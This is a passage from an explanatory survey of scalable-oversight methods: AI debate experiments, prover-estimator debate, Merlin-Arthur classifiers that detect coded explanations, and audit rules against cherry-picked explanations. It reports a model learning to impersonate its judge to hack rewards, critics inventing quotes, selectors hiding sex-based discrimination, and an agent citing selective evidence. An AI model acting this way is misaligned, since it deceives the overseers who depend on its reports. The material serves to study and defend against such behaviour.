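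The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The experts, many of them from a university debate team, had read the story and could reveal short quotes. Software marked the real quotes, so the judge knew they were genuine but could not see the surrounding text. This is the same problem as in the example of Bob's files, with sentences instead of applicants.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar tests with language models as experts. For each argument, they generated 16 drafts and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges in each study chose the correct answer from two options.

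| Experts | Judges | No expert | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the 2023 study, judges who heard from one human adviser (consultancy) saw 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for judges of human debates, but were wrong more often. In about half of their mistakes, a dishonest adviser had kept the key passage from them. When judges of debates made mistakes, the honest debater had often failed to use a helpful passage. These proportions are rough because there were only about 25 mistakes of each kind, but they suggest that better debaters would make debate more reliable, while better advisers would make consultancy less reliable.

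In 2023 tests with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over a single adviser, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 74% when it argued for a true one. Khan and colleagues later found that judges' accuracy fell as advisers were made more persuasive, but rose as debaters were. Developers commonly train models by rewarding them for persuading a judge, which makes the judge less reliable when there is only one adviser.

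These results depended on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### When the judge can see everything

Michael and Khan and their colleagues hid the story from the judge, so a debater could help just by finding the right quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. On those tasks, debate was slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, or no better.

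The studies that hid the stories from the judge are more relevant to an auditor who can't read 3,000 test results. But an auditor may also have all the evidence and be unable to understand it, and the early results for that situation are much less encouraging.

The single adviser in these studies may also have been an unfairly weak comparison for debate, because it had to defend a false answer half the time, while a real adviser usually argues for the answer it believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites criticism of this benchmark and instead uses "open" consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer.

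Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made this fairer comparison on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

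In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had largely stopped checking solutions and was summarising what each side said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor could check the same two things before relying on a critic: whether it finds errors she misses, and whether she still looks at the evidence after reading its opinion.

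Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit and used fewer resources.

### People and models as judges in 2026

The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 507 participants judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced each group so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, or one copy argued for a single claim.

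Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among those who heard from a single adviser instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The increase after debate is good evidence that an opponent can help people correct a false belief. However, 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and each of these groups had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could also be due to chance. Accuracy may have been so much lower than in the studies with stories partly because the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

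Combining several people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy.

The results for models as judges were mixed. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more models to a panel didn't significantly improve its accuracy. An auditor who planned to use a model as a debate judge would need to test that model first.

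### Training models by debate

Most of these studies tested debate with models that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model, as Irving and colleagues had intended. The model solved difficult mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each solution and supplied the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

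When the model trained alone with the judge, it learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's own reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then added a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The impersonation did not develop, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers as before. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

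Some critics pointed out real gaps in a solution, but others quibbled about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotes from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it had the solution in front of it. Checkable evidence therefore protects a judge only if the judge checks it. Allowing the first model to reply to the critic made the weakened judge more accurate, so rebuttals may help more during training than Elasky and colleagues found they did with finished models.

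Kenton and colleagues studied only mathematics, where every problem has a definite answer. They expect judges would find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value or interpretation.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the count of Bob's files, the opponent always knew which half contained the false number. Otherwise, it could only have guessed. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that not knowing where the error is can be a serious problem. They asked people to debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest players found a way to win.

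One of the problems Barnes and Christiano fixed closely resembles Bob's selection of files. A dishonest player would make several claims that were all true but misleading as a group. The opponent had to challenge one claim at a time, and none was false. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. Bob's opponent could use that question to argue that five true refusals don't show how the model treats men in general.

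They had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both players know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest example uses the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without revealing them, but finding them can take an impractical amount of computation. A dishonest player says the number has no factors, splits all the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range is empty. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest player doesn't know which. Any range it disputes will probably be empty, so the dishonest player will appear to be right.

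If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and the judge can check five steps at random, she has a 0.5% chance of finding the error. A correct argument of the same length would look almost the same to her. In both cases, one player says the argument is sound and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. She can't always side with the doubter, because then a dishonest player could defeat any long argument by claiming it contains a mistake.

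Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with primes would cause trouble in practice, because an honest player could explain to the judge why such a mistake would be hard to find. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and saw no obvious way to distinguish them from honest ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one player, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly.

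In the last round, the prover's reward is

$$s\,(z - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability, $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and $s$ is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards in earlier rounds have the same form but measure whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

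Suppose that an obfuscated argument consists of ten claims, that one of them is false, and that neither player knows which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 90% and adds that one of the ten must be false. If the prover picks a claim and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The prover also averages zero if it says "too high", so it gains nothing from its obfuscation. The estimator's verdict that the whole argument fails does not change.

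This is a problem for honest provers. If all ten claims are true, a dishonest estimator can still give the same answer, casting doubt on the entire argument with a small error in each probability. An honest prover who shows that one claim is certain gains only 0.1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an argument be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. A chain of claims that all have to be true becomes less stable as it gets longer. A chain of ten such claims has a $\rho$ of 10, because if each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 100%.

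Arguments that combine a lot of independent evidence are more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which corresponds to a 25% chance of error in each, so $\rho$ is 4. With 600 studies in the same proportions, $\rho$ would still be 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover will win on average if it has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller claim it relies on. They also proved that a dishonest prover can't win on average by obfuscation, even if its argument is unstable, against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, so a mistake is more likely to deprive the overseer of a useful answer than to give her a false one. The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects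 an error in the original definition of stability.

The guarantees are weaker in practice than they may sound. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so each round can include only a few. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of smaller claims. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1. Developers might find it hard to train a model on such a small difference. The proof also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly.

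Stability also doesn't protect against missing evidence. If the drug's manufacturer had hidden 30 studies in which the drug failed, the argument from the 60 published ones would be just as stable, but its conclusion could be wrong. An opponent could expose this only if it knew about the hidden studies and could show them to the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even a debate that ends in the correct verdict leaves the debaters free to choose which truths the judge sees.

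## Testing selected features with an opposing selector

One way to check whether selected evidence supports a decision is to have a second program decide from that evidence alone. Suppose Bob built his lending system in two parts. A selector reads the whole application and passes on one entry, and a classifier accepts or refuses the applicant using only that entry. If the classifier nearly always reaches the right decision, this may be because the entry contains the reason for it, or because the selector signals the answer through its choice of entry, regardless of what the entry contains.

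### A code made of sea and sky

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither helps to distinguish a boat from an island. A selector cuts a patch out of each picture and sends it to a classifier. If the selector always sends sea for a boat and sky for an island, the classifier can learn this code and label every picture correctly, even though a person inspecting the patches would see only water and clouds.

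Half of all the pictures that contain sea show boats, but all of the pictures for which the selector sent a patch of sea show boats. The classifier's accuracy reflects the second figure, but someone who reads the patch as an explanation of the picture needs to know the first. Earlier researchers had noticed that a selector and a classifier can arrive at such a code without anyone designing it, when training rewards them only for accuracy.

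### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues add an opposing selector, so their system has three programs, with names borrowed from a type of proof in complexity theory. Merlin is the helpful selector, and Arthur is the classifier. Morgana, the opposing selector, picks features from the same pictures to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur receives each feature without any indication of which selector sent it.

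Morgana can break this code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Reversing the code wouldn't help, because whichever class Arthur associates with sky, Morgana can find sky in a picture of the other class. Arthur therefore needs the option to answer "don't know". Once Arthur gives this answer for sea and sky, Merlin can succeed only by sending part of the boat or the island itself, which Morgana cannot find in a picture of the other class.

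Unlike the judge in the digit debates, Arthur learns along with the selectors, so the developers must know the right class for every training picture.

### What the test measures

Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's feature. Soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class, so a "don't know" answer counts toward soundness. With the code of sea and sky, completeness is 100% and soundness is zero. An Arthur that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness and zero completeness, so an overseer needs both numbers.

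Neither number says directly whether the features are informative. For that, Wäldchen and colleagues use precision. Let $c(x)$ be the class of picture $x$, and let $z$ be a feature that Merlin selects from picture $y$. The precision of $z$ is the probability that another picture containing $z$ belongs to the same class as $y$:

$$\Pr(z;y) = P\big[c(x)=c(y) \mid z \subseteq x\big]$$

A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, while a patch of boat has a precision of 1 if no picture of an island contains it. Averaging over all the pictures gives Merlin's average precision, $\Pr(M)$.

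Mutual information expresses the same idea in bits. It measures how much the uncertainty $H$ about the class falls when one learns that a picture contains the feature:

$$I = H(c(x)) - H(c(x) \mid z \subseteq x)$$

With two equally common classes, the uncertainty starts at one bit. Sea leaves it there and so provides no information, while a patch of boat removes it and provides the full bit. Average precision sets a minimum for the average mutual information:

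$$\text{average } I \;\ge\; H(c(x)) - H_b(\Pr(M)), \qquad H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An average precision of 0.9, for example, guarantees at least 0.53 bits.

Wäldchen and colleagues infer precision from completeness and soundness, which anyone with a set of labelled test pictures can measure. Measuring precision directly by counting the pictures that contain a feature is difficult, because a patch large enough to show a boat will probably occur in only one photograph. Filling in the rest of the picture artificially brings back the off-distribution inputs that made LIME and SHAP easy to manipulate.

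### The min-max theorem

Their first theorem assumes that Arthur and Morgana play perfectly against a fixed Merlin. Arthur fails on a picture if it doesn't get the right class from Merlin's feature, or if Morgana can make it name the wrong one. Let $E$ be the set of pictures where Arthur fails, and let $\epsilon_M$ be the lowest failure rate that any Arthur $A$ can achieve against the best Morgana $\widehat M$:

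$$\epsilon_M = \min_A \max_{\widehat M} P[x \in E]$$

The theorem states that Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1 within some set $D'$ that contains at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_M$ of the data.

To prove this, let $D'$ be all the pictures on which Arthur does not fail. Suppose Merlin selects a feature from a boat picture in $D'$, and an island picture in $D'$ also contains it. Arthur answers "boat" to this feature, so Morgana could fool him by sending it from the island picture. Arthur would then fail on the island picture, which contradicts its being in $D'$.

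Wäldchen and colleagues use a made-up set of 14 pictures to show why the theorem can't provide a simpler guarantee that covers all the data. Class A has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture with six different fruits. Class B has six pictures that each show a different one of those fruits, and one picture with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever possible, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two pictures with six items, so the error is 2/14, or 1/7.

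Yet every fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it provides no information. The theorem is correct about the 12 pictures that remain without the two crowded ones, because a fish there always means class A. But an overseer who assumed that each fish was strong evidence for class A in the full set would be wrong.

### A bound for imperfect players

Merlin's strategy works here because the fish are spread over six pictures in class A and concentrated in one picture in class B. Merlin nearly always has a fish to send, and Morgana can exploit the fish in only one picture. Wäldchen and colleagues call this imbalance asymmetric feature correlation. For a set of features $F$ that Merlin uses to indicate class $l$, they compare how common a feature $z$ is in the other class, $-l$, with how common it is in $l$, counting only pictures that contain something from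 $F$:

$$\kappa_l(z,F) = \frac{P_{-l}[z \subseteq x \mid x \text{ contains a feature from } F]}{P_l[z \subseteq x \mid x \text{ contains a feature from } F]}$$

For each fish, this ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. The asymmetric feature correlation of a data set, $\kappa$, is the highest average ratio for any class and any set of features, where the average uses the worst feature in each picture.

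Real players also make mistakes. A weak Morgana would make Arthur look sound even if Merlin were using a code. The relative success rate $\alpha$ covers this by comparing how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, among pictures that contain one of the features Merlin uses successfully. If they are equally good at finding convincing features, $\alpha$ is 1. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ be the errors in completeness and soundness for whichever class is worse, and let $B$ be the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The general bound is

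$$\Pr(M) \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the classes are equal in size and both errors are 5%. If $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are 1, the average precision is at least 0.90. If $\kappa$ is 10 instead, or if Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, the auditor would measure the same errors, but the guaranteed precision would fall to 0.61, which corresponds to 0.03 bits of information.

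In general, nobody can calculate $\kappa$ for complicated data. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed the number of features in a single data point. This limit is useful if features must be patches of a fixed size, because a picture contains at most about as many patches as pixels. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, each extra pixel doubles the number of features, and the limit becomes too large to be useful.

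### Handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of MNIST digits (2 and 4, or 6 and 9). Merlin and Morgana were either search programs or neural networks that chose a limited number of pixels. MNIST is simple enough that small groups of pixels recur across images, so the researchers could check precision by counting. In one example, 13 images shared the pixels that Merlin had selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s.

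Treating $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ as small constants, they found that the bound was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels but far too low when Merlin could show few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on classifying one of the two digits. It was also too low when Morgana was a search program and Merlin a network, because Morgana could search each test image while Merlin had to rely on its training.

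A second test, with five digits, showed that codes develop in practice. Without Morgana, Arthur still made few errors as Merlin showed fewer pixels, even though the pixels themselves contained less and less information about the digit. With Morgana present and a soundness error below 5%, the researchers' measure of coded information fell to zero, and Arthur made more errors when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

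### Hiding sex in census records

Wäldchen and colleagues also tried to make their own system hide a sensitive feature, as Dimanov and colleagues had done with ordinary networks. They used US census records, removing marital status and relationship (for example, husband or wife) because these largely reveal a person's sex. They then trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin send one entry from each person's record, and penalised Merlin for sending the entry for sex.

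| Soundness required | Penalty for showing sex | Merlin's choice | Discrimination continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Sex | Yes |
| None | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Yes |
| At least 90% | 3.5 | Sex | Yes |
| At least 90% | 10 | Other entries | No, 45% completeness |

The second row shows the same kind of code as the sea and sky example. An auditor who read these explanations would see one man's education and one woman's working hours, both ordinary for an employer to consider. Morgana could defeat this code by sending women's education and men's working hours. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin had to either reveal the discrimination or stop supporting it.

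For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to hide a person's sex from six common attribution methods, one network for each method. Every network still identified sex with more than 98% accuracy, but none of the explanations strongly highlighted it.

When the researchers put marital status and relationship back, Merlin could avoid the entry for sex and still reach a completeness of 71%, mostly by sending relationship. This doesn't violate the theorem, because someone's relationship entry is informative about their sex. The test reveals the substitute, but the auditor still has to decide whether using it is discrimination.

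These records are an easy case for Morgana. The original data have 14 features, with only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them, so a computer can try every combination. The experiment also tests only one way of hiding a feature.

### Codes that could survive

A code can pass the test if the data have the right structure, as in the fish and fruit example. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) studied how hard it would be for Merlin and Arthur to find such a code on purpose. He proved that finding the least informative features that still pass is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP. Under a further conjecture about finding dense clusters in networks, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of roughly $m^{1/8}$ of the worst possible deception, where $m$ is the number of possible features.

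This factor grows slowly. With 10,000 features it is about 3, ignoring constants, so the result does not rule out a code about a third as bad as the worst one. Wäldchen also points out that the result concerns the worst case. Training an ordinary classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers do it routinely. A more practical obstacle is that Merlin and Arthur have to learn their code from the training data, and the code must also work on new data.

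A code can also withstand Morgana because her search is harder than Merlin's. In one constructed example, class A images contain a few lit pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each class A image has a partner in class B with the same lit pixels and many others. For class A, Merlin sends all the lit pixels, and Arthur checks that they add up to the total. For class B, Merlin sends one more pixel than he would for the class A partner, and Arthur only has to count them. Arthur always classifies these images correctly, even though the pixels sent for class A occur in both classes. To fool Arthur with a class B image, Morgana would have to find the few pixels among many that add up to the total, which is another NP-hard problem.

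It also matters that Arthur judges each selector's feature separately. In debate, the judge sees both sides' evidence together, and Wäldchen and colleagues show that this can protect a code. Their example amounts to pairs of neighbouring numbers, such as 3 and 4, where the class depends on whether the smaller number is odd or even. Every number except the first and last belongs to one pair of each class, so it doesn't reveal the class on its own. Merlin always reveals the smaller number. Morgana can either repeat it or reveal the larger one, which shows Arthur the whole pair, and Arthur gets the right answer in both cases. If Arthur had to answer from Morgana's number alone, Morgana could reveal the 4 and break the code.

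### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

Pixels are poor explanations of large photographs, and searching through them is difficult. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore first converts each image into scores for concepts. For photographs, it uses CLIP to score how well the image matches each of 10,000 common words and short phrases. Merlin and Morgana then each choose 32 of these scores to send to Arthur. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects (CLEVR-Hans), they each choose 12 of 64 learned features.

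The table compares this system with one that selects pixels and with an ordinary network that sees the whole image.

| Data set | Ordinary network, accuracy | Pixels, completeness | Concepts, completeness | Concepts, soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
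| COCOLogic (photographs, logical rules) | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (generated scenes) | 97.9% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (generated scenes) | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100% |

On photographs, concepts worked far better than pixels. The pixel system's soundness on CIFAR-100 was still 96.3%, which shows that high soundness means little when completeness is low. The comparison with ordinary networks is less fair, because CLIP was trained on many more images. Before the researchers added the selectors, Arthur reached 86.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet, so limiting it to 32 concepts lowered its accuracy by about 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

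Turan and colleagues did not measure the precision of the selected concepts because an exact combination of 32 CLIP scores almost never occurs in a second image, which leaves too few matches to count. They treat the theorems as motivation and do not claim a guarantee for their results. The soundness figures apply only to the Morgana they trained, which had the same design as Merlin, and a stronger opponent might fool Arthur more often. Readers also have to trust that each score measures the concept named in its label, and the paper cites evidence that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by them.

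The researchers also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. In some versions of CLEVR-Hans, an irrelevant property such as the colour grey accompanies a class during training but not in the final test. When 1% of the CLEVR-Hans3 training scenes lacked the shortcut, the system's accuracy on the final test was 97.1%, compared with 94.8% for a similar classifier trained without selectors. When every training scene contained the shortcut, accuracy was 94.2% with selectors and 95.0% without, although the paper says its system had the highest accuracy in every setting. Morgana can't expose a shortcut that has no exceptions in the training data, because such a shortcut is a perfectly informative feature by the definition of precision.

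### Selecting passages for a language model

Companies often give a language model retrieved documents and ask it to answer from them. A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the documents, since it may have learned the answer in training. A citation doesn't show this either, because, as Parcalabescu points out in the article *Bounding Hallucinations*, a model can answer from another source and then pick a genuine quote to go with the answer.

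*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses the three-player game to train models to rely on the documents. Arthur is the language model. A separate method hides each part of a document in turn and measures how this changes the model's probability of giving the right answer. Merlin then hides the parts that matter least, and Morgana hides the parts that matter most. In an example from Parcalabescu, a buyer reports a defect 15 working days after finding it, but the contract allows only ten. Morgana removes the clause with the deadline but leaves one that requires written notice. Because the buyer did write, a careless model answers that the notice was valid. It should answer that the documents don't settle the question.

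The experiments used three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and three sets of questions. When Morgana had edited the documents, the trained models gave wrong answers 25 to 60 percentage points less often than the original models, and 2 to 50 points less often than models with ordinary additional training. The paper counts a correct answer to Morgana's version as sound, but Parcalabescu uses a stricter definition that requires the model to decline to answer. A model that still gives the right answer after Morgana has removed the evidence probably remembered the answer.

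The guarantee is weaker than the improvement suggests. To apply the theorem to free text, Deiseroth and colleagues reduce every answer to correct or incorrect. They calculate that 90% completeness and 90% soundness would guarantee 0.28 of a possible 1 bit. Even this figure depends on effectively setting $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ to 1, and nobody knows $\kappa$ for ordinary text.

### Obstacles to overseeing language models

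Arthur must decide from the selected features alone, so the method applies only to systems that developers build for it, and Bob could not use it to explain his existing model. If he rebuilt his lending system in this form, an auditor could test it with her own Morgana, as Wäldchen and colleagues suggest for hiring decisions. She could treat the system's past decisions as the correct labels, without needing to know who deserved a loan, and check whether the entries Merlin showed really distinguished accepted applicants from refused ones.

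Overseeing an AI agent, such as the one that cited five of its 3,000 tests of Bob's model, is harder. The tests could serve as features, but what one test means may depend on the settings of another. The agent also makes claims that are not extracts from the log. To train an Arthur for this task, the auditor would need many earlier investigations in which someone had established the right verdict, but overseers most need help where no such verdicts exist.

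The auditor would also need a Morgana about as good at searching the log as the agent is. If Morgana rarely fooled Arthur, the agent's evidence might be sound, or Morgana might have missed the tests that would have fooled Arthur. The measured soundness would be the same in both cases, and the auditor would have no direct way to measure $\alpha$.

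## Rules and audits that limit the provider's choice

The Merlin-Arthur test needs a system built for it and an opponent that searches as well as the provider does. An auditor who has neither can still limit Bob's choices. She can make him declare his procedure before he sees the applications, choose the cases herself, open his records at random, test his model directly, or require a model that people can read. These measures are listed roughly in order of how much freedom they take from him.

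### Fixing the procedure in advance

Bob benefits from having many valid explanations only if he can see them before he picks one. Suppose gender appears in the explanation in 70% of his counterfactual program's runs on Alice's application. If he has to send the result of the first run, he has a 30% chance of leaving gender out. If he can try ten random seeds and send the result he prefers, his chance is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%.

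Because auditors rarely detect cherry-picking afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. Providers should disclose every setting, every random seed and the amount of computation they used. They should report computation as a number of iterations or model evaluations, because the same time limit can produce different results on a faster computer. Where a method involves chance, a policy should determine the seeds, for example through a list declared in advance or a rule for combining the results of several seeds.

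For Bob, a full declaration might look like this:

| Choice | What Bob declares in advance | What he could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One trained model and its seed | Train several and keep the one with the most convenient explanations |
| Method | One program, its settings and its number of iterations | Switch programs until one leaves out gender |
| Seeds | A list that someone else drew up | Rerun the program until gender disappears |
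| Ranking | Fewest changes first | Find a rule that favours the explanation he has already picked |
| Ties | The first explanation found | Choose freely among explanations with equal scores |

Fixing only some of the provider's choices may achieve little. In the census experiments by Hinns and colleagues, switching between versions of the program DiCE affected the quality of the explanations more than changing the seed within one version. A rule that fixed the seed but let the provider choose the version would therefore leave the larger source of variation uncontrolled.

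Bob also has to declare the procedure before the applications arrive. Otherwise, an auditor can repeat the procedure but can't tell how many others he tried. If he deposits the declaration with a regulator beforehand, secret extra runs on Alice's application don't help him, because he has to send whatever the declared procedure produces.

Before declaring a procedure, the provider could still test dozens on last year's applications and pick the one whose explanations mention gender least often. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to agree on standards for each field, covering the ranking rule, the features an explanation may change, the types of model and the methods. They also advise auditors to repeat the declared run and to try other seeds and settings. If a slightly different setting turns an explanation about income into one about gender, the auditor knows that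 the declared result depended on the choice of setting.

### Cases that the auditor picks

To find out whether Bob follows his declared procedure, the auditor has to check some of his explanations. If a proportion $p$ of them deviate detectably from the stated rule, a random sample of $n$ cases contains at least one deviation with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the census experiment where the provider claimed to change the fewest features, $p$ was 8%. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases will find a deviation 57% of the time. Checking 50 cases raises this to 98%. The table also covers rarer deviations and an auditor who recognises only half of the deviations she looks at.

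| Cases checked | 8% deviate | 8% deviate, auditor recognises half | 1% deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 87% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98% | 63% |
| 300 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from all of Bob's explanations, and that Bob doesn't know which ones she will draw. An auditor who asked for the first ten cases in that experiment would have found nothing. A provider who knew that auditors always start at the top of the list could follow his rule only there. The formula also treats the draws as independent, so it slightly understates her chances when she samples a large share of the files.

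A sample with no deviations doesn't rule out many in the remaining cases. If the auditor checks 50 cases and finds no deviations, she can be 95% confident only that the deviation rate is below about 6%. For a lender with 10,000 refusals a year, a rate just under that limit would affect almost 600 people.

She can do better if she suspects where the deviations are. If all of them concern refused women, who make up a fifth of the cases, an overall rate of 8% means that 40% of the explanations sent to these women deviate. A random sample of ten explanations sent to these women would then reveal at least one deviation 99% of the time.

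Sampling cannot detect a problem in the rule itself. If Bob declared a rule that leaves out gender and followed it, $p$ would be zero no matter how many files the auditor checked.

### Random records and direct access

The auditor can also randomly sample the evidence behind the explanations. As the urn experiment showed, requiring Bob to hand over five files does little if he chooses them. If the auditor instead draws five of his 50 files at random, there is a 93% chance that at least four belong to men whom the model accepted, and she spends no more time reading.

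The same approach works for the AI agent that ran 3,000 tests and cited five. If a tenth of the tests went against its conclusion, 50 random entries from the log would almost certainly include one of them. But the log has to be complete. If Bob can delete files, or the agent can edit its own log, a random sample of what remains is still selected evidence. A separate system that numbers and stores each record as it comes in would make gaps visible.

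With direct access to the model, the auditor doesn't depend on existing records. She can resubmit Alice's application with only the gender changed and see whether the decision changes. This single query shows whether the decision depended on Alice's gender, which Bob could leave out of any number of valid explanations. To learn how often the same thing happens to other applicants, the auditor would need to repeat the test on a random sample.

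### Models that people can read

Bob would lose much more freedom if he had to use a published scorecard. If it gave men 30 extra points, anyone could see that. Alice could calculate her score and work out every change that would have been enough to change the decision, so Bob would gain little by choosing which one to mention.

Bob could still pick whichever of several equally accurate scorecards looks best, or replace gender with an entry that reveals it, such as the applicant's title. Readability is also a matter of degree, and a public scorecard with 500 entries is hardly readable. For many tasks that language models perform, such as testing another model and writing a report about it, nobody has a readable substitute.

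Hinns and colleagues note that European law encourages explainability but doesn't limit how complicated a model may be. They cite research showing that policy debates often treat post hoc explanations as the main way to make a system transparent. A regulator who wanted readable models for loans would have to require them explicitly.

### Proving that Bob followed the stated method

Many companies refuse to publish their models, which gives them another opportunity to mislead. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, switch models for certain customers, or replace the model after an audit.

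Their system prevents such switching with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string that Bob computes from his model and publishes. It reveals nothing about the model, but he cannot later find a different model that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets him convince Alice that he did a calculation correctly on secret numbers without showing them to her.

The procedure has three steps:

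1. Before any applications arrive, Bob commits to the numerical weights of his model and to a secret random number. The general design of the model is public. He either publishes the settings of the explanation method, a version of LIME, or commits to them as well.
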